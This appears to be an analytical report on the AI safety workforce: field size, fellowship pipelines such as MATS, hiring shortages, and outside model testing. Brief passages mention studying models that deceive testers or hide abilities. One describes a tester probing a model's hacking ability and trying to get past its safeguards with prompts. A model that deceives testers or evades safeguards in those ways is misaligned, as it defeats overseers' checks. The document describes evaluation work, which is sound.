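| ITER fusion experiment | about 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 FTEs in all |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider | about 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators worldwide |

If a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem, the AI safety field might already be within a factor of two of the size it needs.

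This is weak evidence. The numbers came from ChatGPT with web search, and the CERN figure varies fivefold depending on who is counted. Three of the four projects are famous because they succeeded, and a fair sample would include problems that as many people failed to solve. The fourth, ITER, dates from 2006 and has not yet produced fusion, so it is little evidence that a few thousand people are enough.

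The successful projects also had advantages that AI safety lacks. The genome researchers knew what they had to sequence and could tell when they had finished. The vaccine's developers relied on decades of work by scientists not counted in the total, and they could test the vaccine in a trial. There is no agreed test that would show a very capable AI system is safe.

The comparison also leaves out time. If 3,000 people had worked on the Human Genome Project for all 13 years, they would have put in 39,000 person-years. A field of 2,000 would need almost 20 years to match that, and many people in AI safety doubt they have that long.

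Someone else in the discussion allowed that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought it much worse to have too few than too many. The argument can be made exact. Suppose F(n) is the probability that n people are enough, each missing person does harm worth a, and each unnecessary person wastes b. Hiring one more person is worthwhile as long as the expected harm she prevents exceeds the expected waste, so the best size for the field is the n at which

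F(n) = a / (a + b)

If having one person too few does nine times as much harm as having one too many, the field should grow until there is a 90% chance that it is big enough. If the number needed is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1,000 to 11,000, that means 10,000 people, compared with 6,000 if the two harms were equal.

The argument supports aiming above the best guess, but it doesn't show what that guess should be. If the number needed lay between 1,000 and 3,000 instead, the same nine-to-one cost ratio would give 2,800 people, not far above the field's present size. The argument also treats the cost of each extra person as fixed, but a sudden crowd of beginners would take up the time of the experienced researchers who have to supervise them.

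In a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace and cited by 80,000 Hours, 70% of respondents said AI safety research should have a higher priority than it does. They were not asked how many people should work on it.

It would be better to estimate how many people are needed from the work itself, as health planners do when they start from the care patients require. This looks possible for testing. Suppose ten companies each release four very capable models a year, and each model needs separate tests for five kinds of danger. If each of the resulting 200 sets of tests takes three people two months, the testing requires 100 full-time staff, and testing twice as thoroughly would take 200. These inputs are invented, but a regulator could replace them with real ones. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate.

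Research is much harder to plan this way. No one knows how many person-years it will take to find a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, or whether current approaches can do it at all. Any total for the field therefore combines a testing workload that planners could estimate with a research problem of unknown size.

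## How do people enter AI safety work?

Researchers usually enter AI safety through a fellowship, a paid or mentored programme in which newcomers spend a few months on a project with help from someone already in the field. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026 and reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some fellows have already completed a course, a bootcamp and a part-time project, while others come from a doctorate, a security team or a government office.

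### From a first course to a first job

People often start with an online course. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs courses on technical AI safety and AI governance in which participants read about the main risks and discuss them in small groups. Such courses teach the field's vocabulary and arguments, but not how to run an experiment.

Technical bootcamps teach practical skills. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and spends four or five weeks on the programming behind safety research, such as building a small language model and examining what happens inside it. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day bootcamps, pays all the costs, and has one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy.

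The next step is a part-time project. In SPAR, a mentor proposes a research question and participants work on it remotely and without pay, so they can keep a job or continue a degree. One recent round took about 300 people. Participants can finish with research to show and a mentor who can describe how they work, and both help with fellowship applications.

The whole sequence can take 18 to 24 months. For example, a physics student might take a course in September, attend a bootcamp in January, do a part-time project in the spring and start a summer fellowship in June. She might then get an extension of six to twelve months, as many fellows do, before starting her first permanent job.

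Few people seem to follow every step. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay used the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 fellowship alumni to trace moves between programmes. He found that 13 people had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, the best-documented full-time fellowship, and seven between ARENA and MATS. These counts leave out programmes that people didn't list, but they are small given that MATS has hundreds of alumni.

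### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS began in late 2021 and runs mainly in Berkeley and London. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026). About 600 of them reached the mentors, who made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants.

For that cohort, a language model screened the applications and graded those that passed. On the track for experimental research, MATS combined the grades into one score:

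score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

It multiplied the grade for research skills by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring field and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. If two applicants would each earn 8 on all three parts before this adjustment, one who has studied language models scores 8.0 and one who has studied ocean currents scores 6.4. The oceanographer can still get in, but she needs to be much better at something else.

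The mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS now matches people using both mentors' and applicants' rankings. It also asks for two references, a 20-minute reasoning test and, for some applicants, a coding test of three to five hours.

One applicant to an earlier round of MATS logged about 22 hours on the application: four on the general form, thirteen on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a trial task. The applicant got full marks on the coding test but was not offered a place, and later accepted one at Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley. This is one person's experience, and the process has since changed, but it illustrates how much unpaid work a rejected applicant may do.

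That coding test may have been a poor use of the applicant's time. In three cohorts, scores on it predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. The whole application explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. This may be partly because MATS had already rejected most of the weak programmers, so the fellows differed little in coding skill. Even so, many rejected applicants would probably have done about as well as some who got in.

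### What MATS fellows get and do

MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month in its 12-week winter 2027 programme and cover their housing, meals and travel. The stipend equals about $77,000 a year, which is generous for a student but a large pay cut for an experienced AI engineer in America. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. The autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks, paid $5,000 a month and was the first under a plan to run three cohorts a year, as MATS (2026) announced.

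Fellows settle on a project with their mentor in the first few weeks. Some mentors discuss only the broad direction, while others go through technical details. Each fellow also has a research manager, who checks on progress, helps with stalled projects and gives career advice. Fellows write a research plan and present a poster at the end, and both count toward whether they get an extension. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another six to twelve months, according to MATS (2026).

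MATS has 631 alumni and says that 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, grew out of the programme.

### How other fellowships compare

Frontier companies now run their own fellowships. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, staff propose research questions and fellows choose among them. Anthropic provides about $15,000 of computing a month and doesn't require a doctorate or previous work in machine learning. OpenAI (2026) started a pilot fellowship in September for outside researchers, who get a stipend, mentors and credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems. Pivotal (2026) runs a London programme where fellows work with outside mentors on technical or policy research.

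| Programme | Length | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, often followed by 6 to 12 months | About 120 in summer 2026 | 4–7% | 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | More than 200 since early 2025 | Not stated | Over 65% published their work, over 35% joined Anthropic |
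| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Not stated | Not stated | None yet, as the first cohort finishes in February 2027 |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, with up to 6 months' extension | About 25 per cohort, 129 alumni | About 3% | Names of employers, but no percentage |

Anthropic's programme also works as a long job trial, since the company can watch someone do research for four months before hiring them. Its results have become less striking as it has grown. An earlier version of the web page *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* reported that over 80% of the first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company. The change may be because a larger intake includes weaker candidates, or because Anthropic doesn't have enough jobs for so many fellows.

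Żurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows covers all such programmes. She based it and the acceptance rates on her own research, which she promised to publish in full but does not seem to have published. She had been in the field for only four months when she wrote. The low acceptance rates are at least consistent with Pivotal's figure, though MATS's rate is above 3%.

A 3% acceptance rate also makes entry sound harder than it is, because people apply to several programmes. If programmes had 2,250 places in total and accepted an average of 3% of applications, they would receive 75,000 applications. If each person sent five, there would be 15,000 applicants, and up to 15% of them would get a place. People can also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for its summer 2026 cohort had applied before.

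Żurek found that several fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, presumably because their organizers thought the remaining applicants were not good enough. Adding places would therefore not necessarily let many more people in.

### Entering without a fellowship

A doctorate is the slowest route, but it gives a researcher time to master a difficult subject. MATS recommends a master's degree or doctorate with a strong supervisor as one way to prepare for its programme. Funding specifically for safety-related doctorates is scarce. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and people can work together, chose 14 students from 240 applications for its 2026 fellowship (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). Many other students study safety with ordinary university funding.

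An engineer at a frontier company may be able to transfer to a safety team. She already knows the company's models and software, and her future manager can ask her colleagues about her. She may not need to change jobs, since safety work at Google, for example, has spread to teams that mainly do other things. No company seems to publish the number of such transfers, so this route could be much larger than it looks from outside.

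Security specialists have skills that safety organisations need, such as protecting a model from theft. Żurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security. Few programmes help security staff move into AI safety, although MATS now has a track for them. Ordinary software engineers can move too. The engineer who tested the shop's refund agent already knows how to design trials, find weaknesses and read logs, which make up much of the work of evaluating frontier models. She would still have to learn to test for dangers that shops don't worry about, such as a model that hides what it can do.

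Żurek found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI governance and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. Location and nationality matter more in policy work than in research. American policy jobs are mostly in Washington and European Union ones in Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Government internships matter because reading is a poor way to learn how officials make decisions.

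People who want to run organisations rather than do research have fewer ways in. Żurek entered through a six-month track at Astra for people who build up the field, and she can't imagine having got in from outside without something similar.

### Do 80% of fellows go on to work in AI safety?

This claim comes mainly from MATS, which in January 2026 put the share of its alumni working directly in AI safety or security at about 80%. Its website now gives 75% for people who finished before 2026. The older figure covered people who took part before 2025, according to Żurek, so more recent fellows have probably done less well. If a third of the alumni took part in 2025 and the older ones are still at 80%, the share for 2025 is 65%:

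(2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 65%) = 75%

The newest alumni may need more time to find a job. They may also be competing with the much larger number of people who now finish fellowships each year.

Clay's data for several programmes also suggest about 80%, but he included only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who went into banking has less reason to list it than someone who applies for safety jobs. Clay also had no formal definition of AI safety work and judged the profiles by eye.

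Surveys have a similar problem, because alumni who left the field are less likely to answer. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked what 17 programmes had published and found that only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. MATS was one of the more open programmes, and the survey she examined had a response rate of 46%. If 46% of alumni answer and 80% of those work in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% to 91%, depending on how many of the others work in the field. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part and treats the results as an upper bound.

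Programmes also count different things as success. LASR Labs, which runs a research fellowship in London, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in "AI safety/security". The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for European AI policy, puts its figure at 70%, or 58 of 83 alumni. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months but doesn't define the term. "Security" is also broad. It can include protecting a frontier model from theft, which clearly reduces a serious risk, as well as securing a bank's chatbot, which is ordinary safe AI engineering.

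MATS's figure could be accurate but still a poor guide to other programmes. Three cohorts of 120 would make 360 fellows a year, about a sixth of Żurek's total, and MATS is one of the most selective and best-funded programmes. Żurek doubts that the share across all advanced fellowships is much above 80% and thinks it may well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

The size of the field gives another reason for doubt. If 75% of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows took jobs in AI safety, between 1,500 and 1,900 people would join in 2026. That would nearly double a field of about 2,000, whereas growth at its past rate would add only 350 to 400. Some of the gap may arise because people who complete two fellowships are counted twice, students return to their degrees, or counts of the field miss people. But given the size of the gap, many fellows probably don't find lasting work in the field,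 at least not straight away.

### How many would have entered anyway?

Even a reliable figure of 80% would not show that fellowships cause people to enter the field. Programmes choose applicants who already want to work on AI safety and are able to. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have found another way in.

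Holton and Yagudin raised the same difficulty when AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme, commissioned their firm, Arb Research, to assess it. The camp attracts people who are already interested in the field, so some who seem to have entered through it might have entered without it. The firm's directors are camp alumni and had reason to be generous, which makes this caution more credible.

BlueDot found that 123 of the 342 people who took its 2022 course were later working roughly full-time on AI safety. But 18 had been doing so before the course, and another 85 had already wanted to. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. By its account, the course brought in fewer than 20 people who would otherwise have stayed out, or less than 6% of those who took it.

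BlueDot says the course helped the other 85 enter sooner. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, likewise said that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers sooner. How much this matters depends on how long the field has. If the course made 85 people start a year earlier, the field would gain 85 person-years, or about three 30-year careers. But if only the next five years matter, the same gain equals 17 extra people working throughout that period. Kidd thinks AI may reach human level within a few years.

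Thomas-Walters adds that a fellow who gets a job may have taken it from someone equally good. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows find jobs in AI safety, but 60 would have done so anyway. The programme has then changed the careers of 20 people. If equally capable candidates would otherwise have filled half of those 20 jobs, the field has gained only ten people.

The 2025 MATS survey gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. When alumni named what had helped them, 32 chose greater research or technical skill, but 30 chose a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV does less than better skills to make a researcher more useful. It mainly helps her beat other candidates, though it also saves employers time in deciding whom to hire.

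Founders create jobs instead of competing for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told MATS that the organisation would not exist without the programme. If he is right, MATS also led to some of the jobs at Apollo, which a placement rate does not count. A few alumni who become founders could account for much of a fellowship's value.

No study seems to have measured the effect of these fellowships against a comparison group. Thomas-Walters found no such study among the 17 programmes, although donors have spent at least $70 million on such schemes. She proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. If their scores were nearly the same, a later difference in their careers would probably be due to the fellowship. Researchers could look up most outcomes on LinkedIn and in published papers, without a survey.

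Kidd opposes choosing fellows by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and want to work with the best people they can find. Thomas-Walters's design avoids this problem, since it uses decisions programmes have already made. But it would reveal little about the strongest fellows, who were never close to rejection. Thomas-Walters replies that those fellows are the most likely to have entered AI safety anyway.

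The study would need more people than one cohort provides. With 60 fellows just above the line and 60 applicants just below it, researchers would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the fellowship raised the share who enter AI safety by about 25 percentage points. With 600 in each group, they could detect a difference of about eight points, but several programmes would have to combine their records. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

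## Why do AI safety teams report a shortage when thousands apply?

AI safety teams have many more applicants than they can train. SPAR, the part-time research programme, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, according to Kairos (2026), which runs it. Many of the applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also grew. Yet managers across the field say they cannot find the people they need. There can be a shortage despite so many applications because most applicants are beginners, while most teams want people who can work with little supervision.

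### How many fellows are there for each new post?

McAleese counted 604 full-time equivalents in technical safety in 2025 and estimated growth of 21% a year, which adds about 127 posts in the following year:

604 × 0.21 ≈ 127

Żurek expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, or 16 to 20 for each new post.

This calculation leaves out vacancies created when people leave. If a tenth of the staff left each year, teams would also need about 60 replacements. McAleese probably missed some posts too, and the field may be growing faster than he thought. But even if the field had twice as many people and grew by 40% a year, there would be four or five fellows for each new post.

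Job adverts provide a separate check. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Żurek (2026) analysed AI safety and security adverts from 80,000 Hours' job board over the three years to March 2026. Research was among the main skills for 1,571 of them, or about 524 a year. Some adverts cover several hires or appear more than once, and many organisations fill posts without advertising.

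| Basis | Posts a year | Fellows per post |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 604 FTEs, growing by 21% | 127 | 16–20 |
| The same, with a tenth of staff replaced each year | 187 | 11–13 |
| Twice as many FTEs, growing by 40% | 483 | 4–5 |
| Job-board adverts that call for research skills | 524 | 4–5 |

The number of fellows also overstates the number of people looking for a job. Kairos's *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) lists the 20 programmes behind the total. They include part-time schemes such as SPAR, whose participants may not be looking for a job, and several that train policy researchers, who would not apply for technical posts. Some people also complete more than one programme. If only half of the fellows wanted a technical job, there would be two to ten fellows for each post. They would also compete with people who never did a fellowship.

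### Why teams turn beginners away

MATS has twice asked employers what they lack. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), its staff interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Both studies summarise impressions from the interviews and don't show how many people held a given view. MATS chose the interviewees, and few of them worked on governance. MATS also has an interest in the subject because it trains junior researchers, although the main finding, that employers struggle to absorb people like its fellows, is awkward for it.

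Teichman found that the main obstacle for technical teams was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so a team can't grow quickly even with more money. Teams therefore look for people who can choose a problem, plan the work and carry it out more or less alone. Beginners who need help to reach that level don't get hired, so they don't gain the experience to supervise others later.

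An invented example shows how this limits the whole field. Suppose 100 senior researchers each supervise two juniors, and a junior takes five years to become independent. If the 200 juniors are spread evenly over those five years, 40 become independent each year. If half of them go on to supervise others, the field gains 20 supervisors, or 20%, in the first year. If every team instead hired only people who were already independent, the field would eventually stop producing new supervisors, however many beginners applied. That choice would be sensible for each team, as it is for companies that leave the training of junior developers to others.

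Scarce supervision also affects how teams choose among applicants, because a bad hire would take up supervisors' time. Teichman's interviewees trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew, more than qualifications, interviews or even publications. This helps explain why fellowships, which double as long job trials, matter so much.

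Selection data from MATS suggest that some good applicants miss out for lack of places. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (MATS, 2026) reports that mentors ranked 189 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS made offers to 126 and waitlisted the other 63. Unless mentors ranked people they did not want, they could have used 50% more fellows. The fellowships that leave places empty seem instead to have too few good applicants.

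The bottleneck varies between organisations. Some large ones told Teichman that they could have supervised more people but that internal headcount limits prevented it. Kairos now thinks that the most promising people in its programmes start doing useful work within five to nine months, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. In SPAR, these people are roughly the top tenth of participants. Kairos searched its records and found about 80 people who had gone on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. That is a small number for programmes that now take hundreds of people a year, though Kairos calls its count conservative and recent participants have had little time to find work.

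Higher pay might solve part of the problem. The employers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work from the start, but most had fewer than 50 staff and could not match big technology companies' salaries. Some of their vacancies may therefore reflect low pay rather than a shortage in the economist's sense.

But pay probably doesn't explain the whole shortage. In a comment on the 2024 MATS study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were the team's most important hires and that a lack of them would probably limit its growth. Anthropic can afford high salaries, but the team wanted managers who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing people and believed in its research, and few people meet all three conditions.

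### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The 2024 study sorted safety researchers into three types. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next experiment. A Connector links theory to experiments and comes up with new lines of research. An Amplifier understands the research well enough to help with it, but is best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

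Suppose a team is studying whether models deceive their testers. A Connector might propose a new explanation for why a model would hide an ability. An Iterator might test that explanation on five models in two weeks. An Amplifier might notice that two colleagues are running the same experiment and get them to divide the work. Experienced researchers often fit more than one type.

In 2024 most teams wanted Iterators, because they had long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run. Organisations with fewer than ten people had usually formed around one Connector's idea and did not want a second Connector. As they approached 20 people, they began to need Amplifiers to manage everyone. One of the study's authors said that interviewees typically asked for 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

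Teichman found that teams still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but demand for Amplifiers had grown. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that the companies increasingly wanted one person who had the skills of both an Iterator and a Connector, or at least an Iterator with very good judgement about what to study.

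Planning a career around these forecasts would be risky. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later, and Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked how well that study had held up. A Connector who starts training now may find in two years that employers value new ideas but still do not advertise jobs for people who produce them.

Interviews with employers also miss the jobs that new organisations would create. One reader of the 2024 study compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company that already has a chief executive will say it needs no more, even though the economy may need more companies. The field could need more Connectors to start new research programmes even if no current employer wants to hire one.

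### Safety jobs at the frontier companies

Frontier companies separate safety research from building safeguards into products. A researcher might find a way to detect that a model is about to help someone make a poison. An engineer must then turn that into a safeguard that works for millions of users. It must stop the poisoner but still let a nurse ask about an overdose, and it must not make the model worse at programming, following instructions or getting facts right.

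Teichman reports that people cannot learn to make these trade-offs outside the companies, and that the work requires senior software skills, usually built over years in industry. The companies therefore fill most of these posts with their own engineers, who know the standards new code must meet. A fellow with three months of research experience has a better chance of getting a research post than one of these, especially if she specialises in testing language models.

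A company can also expand its safety work through internal moves, without creating many openings for fellows. If Google transfers ten engineers to work on safeguards, ten more people do safety work, but no outside applicant gets a job. Google may have to replace the engineers on their old teams, probably with people who have ordinary software skills.

Research at these companies also requires strong engineering. The member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that one of the team's best-known papers would have been impossible without engineers who solved very hard technical problems. In Żurek's job-board data, 39% of the 645 adverts from AI companies called for software engineering and 37% for research, with some calling for both. A fellowship that teaches people to design experiments but not to work in a large codebase prepares them for only part of what the companies want.

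### Which roles are hardest to fill?

Almost every account of the shortage mentions research managers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* explains that the job takes management experience and some knowledge of the research, but that people who know the research generally want to do it themselves. Much of this evidence comes from MATS, since 80,000 Hours based its article on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, and Żurek also relies heavily on the organization. The comment from Anthropic is useful because it comes from a separate employer, though it dates from 2024.

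The evidence of demand for security specialists is firmer because it comes from counting adverts rather than from people's impressions. Information security was a main skill in 683 of the 3,654 adverts on the job board, including nearly half of those from AI companies. But these numbers do not show how long the posts stayed unfilled. Some of the posts, such as a product manager for AI security at Google, may involve more ordinary product work than AI safety. Żurek says future demand is uncertain because AI models are getting better at finding security flaws.

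In policy, employers want people who understand both the technology and how governments work. Teichman found that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports that 38 leaders of AI safety organisations had trouble finding people with policy experience (one to three years could be enough), Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety. It doesn't give the number of leaders who mentioned each group, and Żurek found almost no recent public evidence on what governance organisations need.

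Operations staff run everything around the research, from payroll to hiring rounds. Kairos counts them among the "generalists" it considers the field's scarcest people, along with programme managers, chiefs of staff and people who build the field by running courses or supporting student groups. It says that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants but only up to five who meet the main requirements.

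Kairos counted about seven programmes for non-research careers, with around 300 fellows in 2026, far fewer than in research. Even those 300 are spread across careers including journalism, politics and starting companies. The difference in training is well documented, but the claim about qualified applicants is anecdotal. Kairos does not name the organisations it relies on for that claim, and it uses the same post to advertise a new programme for generalists that it helps to run.

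Grantmakers decide which people and projects donors should fund. Żurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people do this for AI safety and that they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, has struggled to find suitable candidates. Hazell knows the work well, but nobody seems to have published a proper count.

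Grantmaking teams can grow, however. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled over the same period. People in the field disagree about how much experience the job requires. 80,000 Hours describes grantmaking as something people move into after becoming expert in a field, but Hazell joined Coefficient Giving soon after finishing graduate school. Donors also need fewer grantmakers if they make larger grants. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years, which leaves many smaller spending decisions to Kairos.

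The evidence on founders is the weakest. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers too much status and people who start organisations too little, which discourages potential founders. He admits that he has less evidence than he would like and, as a founder, a conflict of interest. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, by another founder, argues that existing organisations grow too slowly to use all the available talent.

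A reply to Kidd warns against urging beginners to start organisations, because founders have to make hard decisions about what is worth doing without a mentor and may not discover their mistakes for a long time. Żurek found no solid evidence that founders are scarce and guessed that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, of which perhaps only a few have much effect. If so, a lack of good organisations may be a bigger problem than a lack of willing founders.

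### Is hiring itself at fault?

Some applicants say that suitable people are applying but employers fail to recognise them. People with ten or twenty years' experience in government, law or business describe adverts that bundle several jobs into one, use terms unknown outside the field and do not describe a strong candidate. They also complain of long series of unpaid tests, interviewers who cannot judge their work and unexplained rejections.

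Kairos's report of hundreds of applicants and at most five suitable ones is compatible with this. Its main requirements are general competence, a good knowledge of AI safety and strong commitment to the cause. Suppose 400 people apply, of whom a quarter are competent. If a fifth of those know enough about AI safety, and a fifth of that group are committed enough, only four people qualify:

400 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 4

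If the employer instead taught AI safety after hiring, it would have 20 people to choose from. The gain would be smaller in practice, because people committed to a cause usually learn about it.

Some evidence suggests that employers could teach this knowledge. The 2024 study found plenty of potential Amplifiers in the general workforce and reported that organisations had often successfully hired people with little background in AI safety for these roles. Several leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours said that, outside technical research, a talented person could learn enough from a BlueDot course or a fellowship. BlueDot says that employers regard its free, 30-hour course on AI strategy as a strong sign of motivation. BlueDot is promoting its own course, but if 30 hours are enough to make someone worth interviewing, an employer could give a newly hired manager a week to take it.

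Kairos replies that the answer depends on how much the job requires knowledge of AI safety. An accountant or lawyer can do good work without knowing much about it, so organisations can hire one from outside the field. But the person who runs a fellowship has to decide which mentors to invite and which research to support, and someone new to the field may miss a good opportunity or choose badly. A reader who runs educational programmes agreed, saying that her organisation had struggled with outside hires because knowledge of the field mattered so much.

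The disagreement is sharpest over people who build up the field. Żurek wrote that almost no groups of candidates outside AI safety had experience of this work. A reader found this astounding and pointed to environmental, labour, religious and health movements, which have organised people for decades. The Sierra Club alone has chapters in every American state. Żurek accepted that such people exist but said they were hard to find, because they don't call themselves fieldbuilders and have no common professional network. It seems a recruiter could solve this by searching for "chapter organiser" or "programme director" instead.

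The field may also lose some good researchers through poor selection, since people who review thousands of applications have little time for each, as Żurek points out. But for technical research, clearer adverts and better selection would mostly change who gets the available places, because they would not give senior researchers more time to supervise. Criticism of hiring is more convincing for operations and management, where useful skills are common in other industries and experienced recruits could take work off the researchers.

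An employer could test this by hiring several experienced outsiders, giving them the same short course, and comparing their work after a year with that of people hired from within the field. No AI safety organisation seems to have published such a comparison. Many people in the field expect dangerous AI within a few years. If they are right, leaving a post empty for eight months while looking for the perfect candidate uses up a large part of the time available, which strengthens the case for trying outsiders.

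### Would the proposed remedies work?

Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted trials longer than three months, which they said was often too short to tell whether a fellow was independent or only worked well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. A month may be enough to show whether a programme manager is well organised, but it is less likely to show whether a researcher chooses good questions, since a poor choice may take half a year to become obvious.

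MATS extensions and OpenAI's new fellowship already provide longer trials. An employer learns more about a fellow with each extra month, but that month also uses supervision that could have gone to someone else. Lengthening every trial would therefore make the main shortage worse unless fellows needed much less help as they went on.

Structured assessments by mentors would be cheaper. Employers told Teichman that academic references were little use because every professor calls his students brilliant. They would prefer a standard report on a fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence, written by a safety researcher whose standards they know. Mentors also want their fellows to get jobs, so they might inflate their marks too. Programmes could limit this by asking mentors to rank each fellow against everyone they have supervised, and by checking the rankings against how fellows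 later perform at work. The reports would not help applicants who never got a mentor.

The 2024 study warned that many developers risked "drowning" in a frontier company's code, a weakness that practice in a large codebase would address. Interviewees in 2025 suggested giving fellows a big shared project where they have to find their way around other people's work and submit changes for review. This could make fellows more useful to any large team, and people without a fellowship could get similar practice by contributing to an established open-source project. Neither would teach them how a company balances a safeguard against the other qualities of its products, because that depends on systems outsiders cannot see.

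For policy work, the interviewees recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks instead of standalone research projects. A fellow who helps draft a bill learns whom to ask and when to compromise.

To make good candidates easier to find, Kairos is testing a database called Talent Commons with several organisations in the United States. It lets them share information about applicants and programme participants who agree to it. If MATS turns down a strong applicant for lack of space, another organisation could find her without making her apply from scratch. But the database may reinforce the preference for insiders, since it would not include people who have never applied to a participating organisation.

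Programmes have begun to train more people for work other than research. The first Generator Residency, run by Kairos and the research centre Constellation, brought 27 generalists to Berkeley in summer 2026. Two of them were setting up a three-day workshop for experienced professionals who might move into the field, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. MATS (2026) has added a track for founders and fieldbuilders. These programmes are too new to have shown many results. Training more junior generalists also will not quickly produce the senior managers employers say they lack.

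Bringing in experienced managers from other industries would do more to relieve the supervision bottleneck. 80,000 Hours says that project managers and executive coaches can become excellent research managers without being great researchers. A co-author of the 2024 study estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten Iterators. At that rate, 50 managers would make room for 250 to 500 researchers, or two to four times the growth of 127 posts a year, provided donors paid for them. The estimate assumes that a lack of management stops teams from growing. A manager from a software company can keep projects on schedule but will still need a senior researcher to judge whether the experiments are worth doing.

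## Can governments and outside auditors hire the engineers they need?

Governments and auditors want many of the same experienced engineers that safety teams struggle to find. Britain has recruited more than 100 technical staff to study and test AI models, although it pays them far less than the companies that build the models do. Government bodies in America and Europe seem to have fewer engineers. Six AI companies have also promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, which will increase competition for these engineers.

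### Why outsiders test AI models

A company that tests its own model has a reason to find it safe, since more testing delays sales. The public cannot check the company's work, because the company cannot publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Governments also have reason to employ their own testers, because they cannot respond to a danger that only the companies' staff understand. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants technical expertise "in the heart of government".

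Suppose a government tester wants to know how much a new model could help someone break into a hospital's network. She builds a copy of such a network, gives the model ordinary hacking tools, and records how far it gets in 50 attempts. Then she turns on the company's safeguards and tries to get past them with prompts. She needs the company's cooperation for the first test, because the public version of the model might refuse to take part. If she gets the model only two weeks before release, she also has to build the network before it arrives.

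Auditors examine the company as well as the model. They ask who read the tester's report, who had the power to delay the release, and whether anyone fixed the reported faults. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Experience in one role does not qualify someone for the other. Her firm sells such audits, but the distinction is sensible.

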